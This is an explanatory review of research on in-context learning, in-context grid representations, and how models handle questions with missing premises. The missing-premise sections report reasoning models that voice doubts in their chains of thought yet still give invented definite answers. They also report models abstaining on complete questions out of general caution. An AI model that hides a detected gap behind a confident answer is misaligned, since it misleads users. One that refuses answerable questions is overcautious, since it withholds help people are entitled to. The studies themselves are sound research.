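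### Tasks far from the training data

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proved that when the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a prompt can identify one of them efficiently. In that setting, the examples do more to identify the task than to teach it. If in-context learning mostly selects among tasks the model already knows, it should work less well on unfamiliar ones.

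In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested how well models learn from examples in the prompt. The nine artificial tasks used strings, mazes and made-up symbols so that prior knowledge would help little. Eight required a yes-or-no answer, and the ninth required calculating the balance left in a vending machine. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE each made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 examples in the prompt and several styles of instruction. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

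For six of the tasks, the table compares the accuracy of the best prompt, averaged over the models, with that of the best of three conventional machine-learning methods.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Is the vending machine's final balance correct? | 81% | 84% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 95% |
| Do these stack operations give this result? | 73% | 72% |
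| Is the second string the first one reversed? | 61% | 72% |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16% | not tested |

The conventional methods had 2,000 training cases, so the comparison favours them. The gaps between similar tasks are more informative. Language models nearly solved the task of finding a pattern in a string, but were close to guessing when checking whether a string was reversed. Average accuracy peaked with 50 to 100 examples in the prompt, far more than people normally include.

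With many examples, the rest of the prompt mattered less. Shuffling the examples made little difference, and instructions made of random words did nearly as well as real ones. This may be because the instruction contributes only one factor to the Bayesian formula, while every example adds another.

Accuracy fell as the test problems became less like the examples. It fell nearly three times as fast with chain of thought as with a plain description of the task, although the rate varied widely. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but a weak one. This conclusion rests on a stricter definition of learning than usual, which requires low error on data from any distribution, not just on the kind of data the learner learned from.

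Some of the low scores probably reflect formatting, because de Wynter counted replies in the wrong format as errors. With two examples and no instructions, the models averaged 9% on a yes-or-no maze task where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o did better on average when all its examples had negative labels than when the labels were mixed. This seems to conflict with Liu's result, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o ignored the imbalance. Always answering "no" on a balanced test would score 50%, which is within the 43% to 58% range of GPT-4o's averages in the main experiment.

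De Wynter left out reasoning models, and newer ones are much better at finding rules. The first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark require a model to derive a pattern from input–output pairs, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. These models can infer a new rule from a few examples, but they may still depend on familiar elements. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

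Longer and messier material has been harder for models to learn from. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing new knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country, and set tasks that depend on it. A model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the context. Ten models given the context averaged 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, reached 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on the hardest kinds of task, such as finding a law in experimental data. *MMCL-Bench* (2026), which teaches rules through images, reports 26.5% for GPT-5.4 with extended thinking. In many of the failures on MMCL-Bench, the model got part of the task right but missed one row or step, so a low score doesn't mean that it learned nothing. Both benchmarks predate the strongest current models.

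Examples in a prompt can't easily teach a model to label a distinction it doesn't already make. Gao and Gao found that the models they studied never learned to use some features, however many examples the prompt contained. One was the third letter of a word, which is hard to read from a token that covers the whole word. When they wrote the missing class information into the model's internal states by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The model could copy labels from matching examples, but it had lacked the information needed to find the matches. A reasoning model might get around this by spelling the word out first.

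### What flawed examples do to the answer

If the farmer mislabels one of the notes in the irrigate-or-wait prompt, the model's knowledge of dry soil will probably outweigh the error, but it has no such knowledge to rely on when the labels are "foo" and "bar". In one of Gao and Gao's tests with six examples, changing one sentence so that it contradicted its label lowered the margin by 2.87, which divides the odds of the right answer by about 18.

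A wrong number can do similar damage. If the farmer types 2.1 mm instead of 21 mm for the three-day figure, the straight-line fit predicts 10.6 mm of water use after four days instead of 28. The examples alone point to the wrong answer, though a model that knows how much water maize uses could flag the figure as unlikely.

Correct examples can mislead too. If all the notes in the prompt come from a dry August, every label is "irrigate". Liu's results suggest that a small base model might then answer "irrigate" even for a field full of puddles.

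Examples can also be correct and varied but still fail to show which rule produced them. Suppose the farmer supplies fifty past decisions, all from the east field, which holds 120 mm of usable water. The farmer's actual rule is to irrigate before half the usable water is gone, but the decisions fit a rule of irrigating before 60 mm is gone equally well. Each example multiplies the probability of both rules by the same factor, so fifty examples help the model choose between them no more than one would.

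For the east field, both rules give Saturday. For the west field, which holds only 80 mm, the farmer's rule gives Wednesday, but the fixed limit gives Saturday, which is three days too late. One past decision from the west field, or a sentence stating the rule, would do more to prevent that mistake than another fifty examples from the east field.

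## Structure that a model encodes from context but does not use

The fifty decisions from the east field lacked the information needed to identify the farmer's rule. In other cases, the prompt contains what the model needs, and researchers can find it in the model's hidden states, but the model answers as if it were missing. Most of the evidence for this comes from an artificial puzzle about a hidden map.

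### Words on a hidden grid

In *ICLR* (short for in-context learning of representations), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk, moving at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right. The prompt listed only the words visited, for example "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", and the model had to predict the next one. Any neighbour of the current word was a valid answer, so they scored the model by the total probability it gave to all the neighbours.

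The researchers mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B. For each word, they averaged the model's hidden states over the word's recent occurrences, then plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they differed most. As the walk grew longer, the plot began to resemble the grid, with neighbouring words close together. This internal encoding of new structure from the prompt is an in-context representation. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. In a late layer they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

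A model can retain the ordinary meanings of words while encoding a new structure from context. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two principal components of the model's representations still showed the usual order. The scrambled order appeared only in the third and fourth components, but given enough context, the model still followed it in its predictions.

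### Dirichlet energy

To measure how well the hidden states match the grid, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ_{i,j} A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average hidden state for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is the sum of the squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words, with each pair counted twice, so it is low when those states are similar.

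Suppose four words lie on a line in the order apple, bird, car, egg, and each hidden state is a single number. The last column of the table shows the energy divided by the same sum over all pairs of words, not just neighbours.

| Hidden states of apple, bird, car, egg | Energy | Share of the sum over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 28 | 0.70 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 24 | 0.15 |
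| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | undefined |

In the first row, neighbours differ by 1, so the energy is 2 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 6. The third row has the same order at twice the scale, which quadruples the energy but leaves the share unchanged. The last row has zero energy, but the words would be indistinguishable to the model, so low energy alone does not show that the model has encoded the structure. Park and colleagues ruled this case out by checking that the words stayed distinct.

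The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to predict. This order fits their account, but it would also fit if the model built the grid as a side effect of something else.

### A map or a by-product

The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gives a simpler explanation. The induction heads described in the previous section could do the task by copying. In a random walk, the word that followed "apple" is always a neighbour of "apple", so copying it always gives a valid answer without the model needing a map.

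Copying would also produce the grid pattern. An induction head finds the word that followed "apple" by relying on earlier attention heads, which add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so a word's average hidden state over many occurrences is a mixture of the word itself and its neighbours.

The example of four words on a line shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each word has its own random vector of length 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so all pairs are equally far apart and the energy share is 0.5. Adding the average of its neighbours' vectors to each vector changes the squared distances between neighbours to 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the sum over all six pairs to 11. The share falls to 2/11, or 0.18, close to the 0.15 of a perfectly ordered line.

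The ICLR Blogposts article tested this account by switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered the score from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the plot still looked like a grid. Switching off the 32 heads that attend most strongly to the preceding word lowered the score to about 0.30 and broke up the grid. Switching off 32 random heads left the score at about 0.85. So a model can have an intact grid in its hidden states and still predict badly.

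Copying may not explain all of the results. The heads that attend to the preceding word are active from the start, but the grid appears only late in the walk, and the article doesn't explain why. Ransome's blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* reports that removing the directions that contain the grid lowered the score from 89% to 70%, while removing random directions made no difference. However, if the grid consists of information about preceding words, removing it also removes what the induction heads need for copying. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model uses the grid as a map.

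In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two layouts in one prompt. At intermediate mixtures, the hidden states encoded both layouts at once, in separate directions. Pushing the hidden states towards one layout also moved the predictions towards it, while control pushes of the same size did not. The researchers conclude that copying and a real inference of structure work in parallel.

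### When the walk is in the user's message

Predicting the next word of a walk is a weak test of whether a model can use a map, because the model can succeed by copying. Lepori and colleagues (2026) made the test harder in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They tested three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

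In one format, the walk was at the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, which asked for the next word. The information was the same, but in the second format several formatting tokens separated the last word of the walk from the answer. The models reliably gave a valid neighbour in the first format and struggled in the second.

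Poorer encoding does not explain the difference. Dirichlet energy was about the same in both formats, and if anything the hidden states matched the layout slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. Lengthening the walks to 1,500 words did not solve the problem either. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if researchers can read it from the hidden states but it plays no part in the response.

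The copying account predicts this result. When the model continues the walk directly, the current token is a word from the grid, and an induction head can look up what followed that word earlier. After a user's message, the current token is a formatting marker, so the head has nothing useful to look up. If this account is right, the model may not have used the grid in either format, and copying may have only made it appear to do so when it continued the walk directly.

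### Applying a rule over the grid

The other test, adaptive world modeling, can require more than copying. After the walk, the prompt gives several examples of a rule about positions. If one column of the grid reads "apple, milk, sun, rock" from top to bottom, the rule "two steps down" turns "apple" into "sun" and "milk" into "rock". The prompt doesn't include the rule itself, and the model has to apply it to a new word. The words were placed at random, so their meanings don't help.

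With a one-step rule, the right answer is always a neighbour of the given word, so a model can score fairly well by guessing among the neighbours it has seen. On a line of 16 words, 15 have a next word. The first word has only one neighbour, so the guess is always right. The other 14 have two neighbours each, so the guess is right half the time. The expected score is therefore (1 + 14 × ½) / 15, or 53.3%. It is 52.1% on the 25-word line, 33.3% on the smaller grid and 31.2% on the larger one.

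The four open-weight models did poorly in most settings. Their best results included about 40% on the smaller grid, with both the one-step and the two-step rule. For the one-step rule, that is only slightly above the guessing baseline. For the two-step rule, a model could narrow down the answer by elimination. Only eight words on that grid have a word two steps below them, and the prompt included six of these pairs. Those pairs and the new word account for 13 of the 16 words. Guessing among the remaining three would be right a third of the time, so 40% is weak evidence that a model used the grid.

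Some models scored above 75% on the smaller grid when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so learning the rule was not their main difficulty. The researchers put this whole prompt into the model's own reply, so the format doesn't explain the failure either.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the hidden states of the same words in the walk and in the examples of the rule, and found that they matched the grid less well in the examples. We would expect this if the grid comes from mixing each word with the one before it, since a word in the examples no longer follows one of its grid neighbours. If the hidden states in the walk do form a map, it hadn't carried over to the examples, where the model needed it.

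### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5

A reasoning model can also write down which words are next to each other, draw the grid in its chain of thought and read the answer from that. Lepori and colleagues gave the rule task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with either a 1,500-word random walk or 1,500 pairs of neighbours.

Some of these models did well on lines under both the one-step and two-step rules, and most beat the open-weight models by a wide margin. Their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The researchers limited Gemini's reasoning to 5,000 tokens but report that this made little difference. GPT-5 had no such limit.

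When the prompt described the grid outright, both Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy. They could therefore infer the rule from the examples and apply it correctly, and their difficulty was in getting a usable grid from the walk. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. This was a lenient test, because they didn't have to say where any word belonged. Accuracy on the rule task rose, though not to 100%, when the models were told the grid's size and that the examples mapped one position to another.

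The test can't show whether GPT-5 and Gemini encoded the grid and failed to use it, or never worked it out. Lepori and colleagues had no access to these models' hidden states, so they could check the encoding only in the open-weight models.

Written reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when limited to 128 tokens of reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning, especially at predicting the next word on lines. Lepori and colleagues speculate that a faulty chain of thought can override better information in the hidden states. All four models date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

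### Demonstrations from other grids

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to use the grid by showing them how. Each demonstration contained a random walk, examples of the two-step rule, a new word and the right answer. The final question had the same form, but the words were in different places, so the model couldn't copy its answer from a demonstration. The walks were only 48 to 80 words long, and the researchers left out lines, where copying the word two places back can give the right answer.

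Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, from none to 32, in nine models from seven families. It rose even when the demonstrations used layouts of a different shape, such as a triangular grid instead of a square one. This suggests the demonstrations teach the model what kind of question it is answering more than they teach it any particular map. In an earlier attempt, Lepori and colleagues put three solved rounds in the prompt, all with the same words in the same places, and accuracy stayed poor.

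Matsutani and colleagues then checked whether the demonstrations had improved the encoding. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts information from hidden states, to tell which words were neighbours. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random pair of neighbours above a random pair of non-neighbours, so 0.5 is guessing. In a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the score was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16, so the encoding had not improved. However, the directions that contained the grid in the last layer had changed. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the directions with no demonstrations and with 16 overlapped by only 0.19, while those with 16 and with 32 overlapped by 0.88.

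They propose that the move puts the grid where later steps can read it. To test this, they removed the grid directions from the hidden states and measured how far the log probability of the right answer fell, then compared that drop with the drop from removing random directions. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the 16-word grid.

| Fall in log probability after removing | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
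|---|---|---|
| The grid directions | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 0.052 |

Removing the grid did less harm than removing random directions when there were no demonstrations, but more harm when there were 16. Matsutani and colleagues found that this relative harm increased with demonstrations in all 15 combinations of model and layout they tested, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. They interpret the increase as greater use of the grid.

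But in the table, removing the grid did no more harm with demonstrations than without. The harm rose in eight of the 15 combinations and fell in seven. The comparison changed because removing random directions did much less harm with demonstrations, and that harm fell in all 15 combinations. Comparing with random directions is a reasonable way to allow for answers becoming harder to disturb in general, so the result does support greater use of the grid, but it doesn't show that the grid became a major source of the answers. A new probe could still partly recover the grid after its removal, so the grid's true contribution could be larger.

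Elimination explains much of the gain in accuracy. The Qwen3 models had apparently learned from the demonstrations to pick a word that the examples of the rule hadn't used. They remained nearly as accurate when the researchers shuffled the order of the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours. Elimination doesn't explain the whole gain, because when the models answered with one of the three unused words, they chose the right one more than a third of the time, which is better than chance.

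Larger commercial models gained more and depended less on elimination. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations, even with its reasoning turned off and only a short answer allowed. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered its accuracy, so it must have used the order of the words.

These results show that a prompt alone can overcome much of the failure seen in the earlier study, at least in a strong model, so the failure is not a fixed limit of language models. They also support the earlier finding that a model can encode a layout well but make little use of it, because the encoding was just as good before the demonstrations helped. The researchers didn't test whether current models can do the task without demonstrations when allowed to reason at length.

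Demonstrations from other settings also improved results on ARC-AGI puzzles, on choosing the next action on unfamiliar websites and on making legal moves in the board game Othello. Those gains are harder to attribute to hidden structure because demonstrations also show the expected answer format. The ARC-AGI score also gave credit for each correct square, so copying the input would have earned 51% on the first version of the benchmark.

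### Signals of truth that weaken

In the grid experiments, the model encodes the structure well but fails to use it. Rewording can also weaken the encoding itself. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate true from false statements using the hidden states of ten open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They then altered the statements and tried again, adding typing errors and stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble that of Yoda in *Star Wars*, or translating the statements into French and Spanish.

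For simple factual statements in their original wording, Llama-3.1-8B's probes ranked a random true statement above a random false one at least 96% of the time. The separation weakened as alterations raised the text's perplexity, meaning that the model gave its tokens lower probabilities. The researchers trained a new probe for each alteration, so the drop isn't only due to probes having learned a different wording. The separation weakened at about the same rate for questions that the model had answered correctly in their standard form.

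Haller and colleagues conclude that brittle knowledge probably explains part of the brittleness in benchmark scores, but some of their results limit that conclusion. Negating statements reversed which ones were true, yet it didn't hurt the performance of the more flexible of their two probes. Translation hurt performance considerably without raising perplexity. The probes also read only the last token of each statement, so a change in word order could have moved the information to another position without destroying it. Most importantly, Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases, so their results are more relevant to garbled text than to a question asked in different words.

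### Agents in an unfamiliar setting

An agent often has to work out its surroundings from scattered observations. Suppose an agent takes over the irrigation of a large farm and knows the layout only from an inspection log, which lists the blocks of land in the order a worker walked through them, such as "Mill, Pond, Oak, Pond, Barn". A long enough log shows which blocks are next to each other. If the farmer also gives a few examples of which block drains into which, always two blocks downhill, the agent can work out where the water from Mill will go. This is the adaptive world modeling task in a practical setting, and an agent that fails at it could water a block that is already flooded.

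The most reliable remedy in these studies is to state the layout explicitly, which brought both Gemini models to ceiling accuracy. If nobody has a map, the harness could run a short program to list each block's neighbours from the log and add the list to the context. Keeping an explicit record of what the agent believes, discussed later, serves a similar purpose. Judging by Matsutani and colleagues' results, solved cases from other farms might also help, though someone would have to supply the right answers.

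Developers can locate a failure by asking the agent the same question with and without the map. If it succeeds only with the map, more examples of the drainage rule won't help much. Probing the agent's hidden states for the layout is less informative, because a probe can find a layout that doesn't affect what the agent does. A better check is to swap two blocks throughout the log, keep the drainage examples and the question the same, and see whether the agent opens a different valve when the new layout requires it.

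## Questions with a missing premise

In the grid experiments, the prompt contained everything the model needed. When a user leaves out a necessary fact, the model can't recover it by reading the prompt more carefully. It has to detect that the fact is missing and choose how to respond.

### More than one possible answer

Here is a short word problem:

> A tank holds 1,200 litres and already contains 200. A pump adds 40 litres a minute. How many minutes will it take to fill the tank?

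The pump has to add 1,000 litres, which takes 25 minutes. Without the pump's rate, the answer could be any positive number of minutes. The rate is a missing premise because the other facts allow more than one answer, and adding the rate would leave only one.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define the same thing in terms of proof. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow logically from the premises P. Removing one premise, P_i, creates a missing-premise problem if

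|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P without P_i, Q)| ≠ 1

For the tank, the second number is zero because the remaining facts are compatible with many different numbers of minutes and don't determine which is correct.

A model can respond to a question with a missing premise in at least five ways. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assign a reward to each type of response and use these rewards to train models.

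| Response | Reply to the tank problem without the pump's rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Silent invention | "20 minutes." | −1 |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming the pump adds 50 litres a minute, 20 minutes." | −0.3 |
| Refusal | "There isn't enough information to answer." | 0.3 |
| Conditional answer | "1,000 divided by the pump's rate in litres a minute." | 0.6 |
| Request for the fact | "How many litres a minute does the pump add?" | 1 |

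The order is a debatable judgement about what helps users. For example, someone who can read the rate on the pump's label may prefer the conditional answer, because it saves a second exchange.

### Long reasoning without a refusal

Fan and colleagues built four sets of questions. They generated 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). They made 300 mismatched problems by attaching the final question of one primary-school problem to the story of another, such as a question about pencils after a story about cookies. They also deleted one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and one necessary condition from each of 58 competition problems. People checked the altered problems and discarded any that still had a solution.

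They tested seven reasoning models and five others, all from early 2025 or earlier. The table shows some of the results for GSM8K. The last column counts replies that identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing number.

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number removed | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
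| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

Most of the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, while the other models wrote about the same amount or less. The extra text rarely led to a refusal. When asked for the value of γ + Ξ, the reasoning model s1.1 wrote more than 67 paragraphs, tried reading the letters as Greek numerals and answered 63. But long reasoning doesn't always end this way, since o1 recognised more of the missing premises than any other model in the table. The models without reasoning training still gave a definite answer to about half of these problems.

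The scoring was also strict. For the formulas and the mismatched problems, Fan and colleagues told the judge, GPT-4o, to count a formula containing variables as a definite answer, so a conditional answer, one of the better replies, counted as a failure.

To test whether the models detected the missing premise, the researchers split each chain of thought into steps and used GPT-4o to find doubts about whether the question had an answer. On the GSM8K problems, 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's chains contained such a doubt, on average at the second step, yet the model declined to answer only 16.5% of the time. In one problem, Kyle paid $19.50 for last year's best-selling book, and the question was what the book originally cost. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought raised the possibility that the problem was incomplete, then searched for an assumption that would give a price.

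### Training models to ask

Newer models still had difficulty on the benchmark that Tong and colleagues built, which contains 274 problems checked by three experts. They made a complete problem incomplete in one of six ways:

- deleting a number
- deleting a relationship between two things
- making a relationship vague, so that "his wife's father's son" becomes a member of her father's extended family
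- replacing something in the problem with something unrelated
- replacing a restriction with an irrelevant one
- narrowing a general statement so that it no longer covers the case in question

Each reply is scored from 0 to 100 in steps of 25, with 0 for inventing the missing information without saying so and 100 for asking for it. GPT-5 averaged 20.07, the highest of the existing models tested. A refusal scores 50, so at most 40% of GPT-5's replies could have scored as high as a refusal or higher.

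Some of the problems seem unfair, however. One defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n, but only for numbers below 10, and then asks for 11. The definition doesn't cover 11, but many people would apply it anyway and get 28, which is the answer to the original problem.

For training, Tong and colleagues generated 120,000 incomplete problems and mixed them with complete ones, so that about 30% of the training problems were incomplete. They compared the five-level reward in the first table with two simpler methods. One trained only on complete problems and rewarded only correct answers. The other also used incomplete problems and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to them.

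| Model and training | Score on the 274 problems | GSM8K, complete | AIME 2024, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answers only | 8.7 | 93.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, five-level reward | 51.7 | 91.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, answers only | 5.3 | 94.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, "I don't know" | 49.4 | 89.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, five-level reward | 57.2 | 90.6% | 69.6% |

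Training on incomplete problems made a large difference, but the five-level reward added only 3 to 8 points over simple refusal training. A model that refused every time would score 50. The benchmark also ranks replies in the same order as the five-level reward, which favours models trained with that reward.

Both methods somewhat reduced accuracy on complete GSM8K problems. With the five-level reward, Qwen3-14B's error rate rose from 5.2% to 9.4%. On AIME, a much harder maths competition, accuracy barely changed. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, raising the share of incomplete problems in training from 10% to 50% increased the benchmark score from 28.3 to 53.2 but cut GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 82.1%.

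### Finding the question that settles the problem

A clarifying question helps only if it asks for the missing fact. If the farmer leaves out Monday's soil reading, asking "How dry was the soil?" gets the information needed to choose the irrigation day, but asking "Which variety of maize do you grow?" doesn't. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models can choose the right question, using problems that each lack at most one necessary fact. The model had to pick a question from a list whose answer would make the problem solvable. These are the scores of four models given no examples and no instructions to reason step by step.

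| Model | School maths in words | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 30.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |

The maths problems had three or four variables on average. The logic problems, which asked whether an imaginary person had some property, had 38. The planning problems, about moving blocks into a target arrangement, had 46. The missing fact is easy to spot in a small problem, but in a large one the model has to trace which facts the answer depends on. A simple search program could do this for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

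Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking often failed to ask for the missing fact, even in problems it could solve once it had that fact. It picked the right question for 53.8% of such planning problems, compared with 47.3% of all planning problems. For logic problems, it picked the right question only 37.4% of the time, although it could solve at least one completed version of every problem.

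These tests ended in March 2025, and current models, which are far better at long logical searches, would probably score higher. *QuestBench* also makes the task easier than a real conversation by supplying a list of questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports a test on QuestBench's maths problems in which the model wrote its own questions. Training the model to ask raised the share of problems it eventually answered correctly from 32.0% to 53.9%. These percentages aren't comparable with QuestBench's own scores, because they depend on the final answer as well as the question.

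### Declining to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary fact, such as a question that gives a dog's medicine dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others have no known answer, rest on a false claim or ask about events after the model's training. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model avoids a definite answer by expressing uncertainty, asking for clarification or pointing out the problem.

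Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining, and Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored about the same on average. Reasoning training made models worse at it. Two reasoning models abstained an average of 24% less than the ordinary models their developers had started from. Abstention fell even on maths and science questions from which the researchers had deleted everything before the final sentence, a much more obvious gap than a single missing number. Giving s1.1 a longer reasoning budget improved its accuracy on answerable questions but either left its abstention unchanged or reduced it.

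Like Fan and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in the chains of thought that didn't appear in the final answers. But when they counted those doubts as abstentions, the models also appeared to abstain more often on answerable questions. This was especially true of s1.1, whose developers had trained it to question itself. So a doubt at the second step doesn't always mean that the model has found a gap, and DeepSeek-R1's 95.5% probably overstates how often it detected one.

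Scores for the newest models come from narrower tests. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the right answer was on the list, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised these rates by at most 11.1 percentage points. A high abstention rate can therefore reflect general caution more than an ability to tell which questions have no acceptable answer. This isn't a test of missing premises, however, because the questions were complete.

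### Rewards for guessing and failures to notice

One explanation for these results is that training rewards definite answers. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being correct receives p on average, while a refusal receives 0, so refusing is never better than guessing. If all the training problems are complete, training also includes no cases where the model should ask for missing information.

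A different reward can make refusal worthwhile, but only above some level of doubt. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, give 1 for solving a complete problem or declining an incomplete one, −1 for declining a complete one, and 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer. Let q be the probability that the problem is incomplete, and p the probability that the model would solve it if it were complete. Leaving aside smaller rewards for format and length, the averages are

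declining: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1  
answering: (1 − q)p

A model that solves 90% of complete problems does better by declining to answer only when q, the probability that a premise is missing, is above about 0.66. It could therefore consider a missing premise more likely than not and still do best by answering.

The other explanation is that models fail to detect that a premise is missing, in which case they need to get better at checking what the answer depends on. If a model does detect the missing premise but answers anyway, changing the reward or the instructions should help.

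Some of the strongest evidence for the first explanation comes from prompts that invite a refusal. On a separate set of unanswerable maths problems, the Qwen3-8B model that Tong and colleagues had trained only on answers averaged 8.8 out of 100, so at most 18% of its replies were refusals or better. When they added a sentence telling it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it did so 74% of the time. The added sentence might also have caused refusals on complete problems, so a matching figure for those would make the comparison more convincing.

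*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports similar evidence from current models. When Claude models could choose an option stating that the data were insufficient, their sensitivity to the withdrawal of data rose from 0.25 to 0.44. Their sensitivity in the null comparison stayed at 0.06, so the option didn't simply make their answers less stable.

Evidence about the training itself is more mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues followed a series of Tülu 3 models through stages of training and found that overall abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. But for questions with missing context, abstention fell most sharply at an earlier stage, when the models were trained to imitate example replies. The researchers suggest that those examples contained few incomplete questions. In the experiments by Tong and colleagues, answer-only training cut Qwen3-8B's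 score from 22.8 to 8.7, but they had first trained that model on their own synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B, which did not have this earlier training, rose slightly from 3.3 to 6.2. Answer-only training may therefore make a model ask less often if it already tended to ask, but Llama rarely asked before this training.

Models' hidden states also suggest that failure to detect a missing premise isn't the whole problem. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on the hidden states of six recent open-weight models to separate complete maths problems from incomplete ones. Given one problem of each kind, a probe trained on a different dataset identified the incomplete one 77% to 97% of the time. As with the grids, finding this information doesn't show that the models used it. Using the probe to decide when to abstain worked better than no intervention,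 but worse than adding a one-line instruction to the prompt.

Models do fail to notice a missing premise when finding it takes real work. In one *QuestBench* experiment, models could answer "not sure" to planning problems, 41.8% of which were incomplete. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did so for 1.4% of the problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4.6% and GPT-4o for 0.7%. Giving models that option was clearly not enough here. The ability to notice that something was missing also correlated only weakly with the ability to identify it, at between 0.09 and 0.29 depending on the type of problem.

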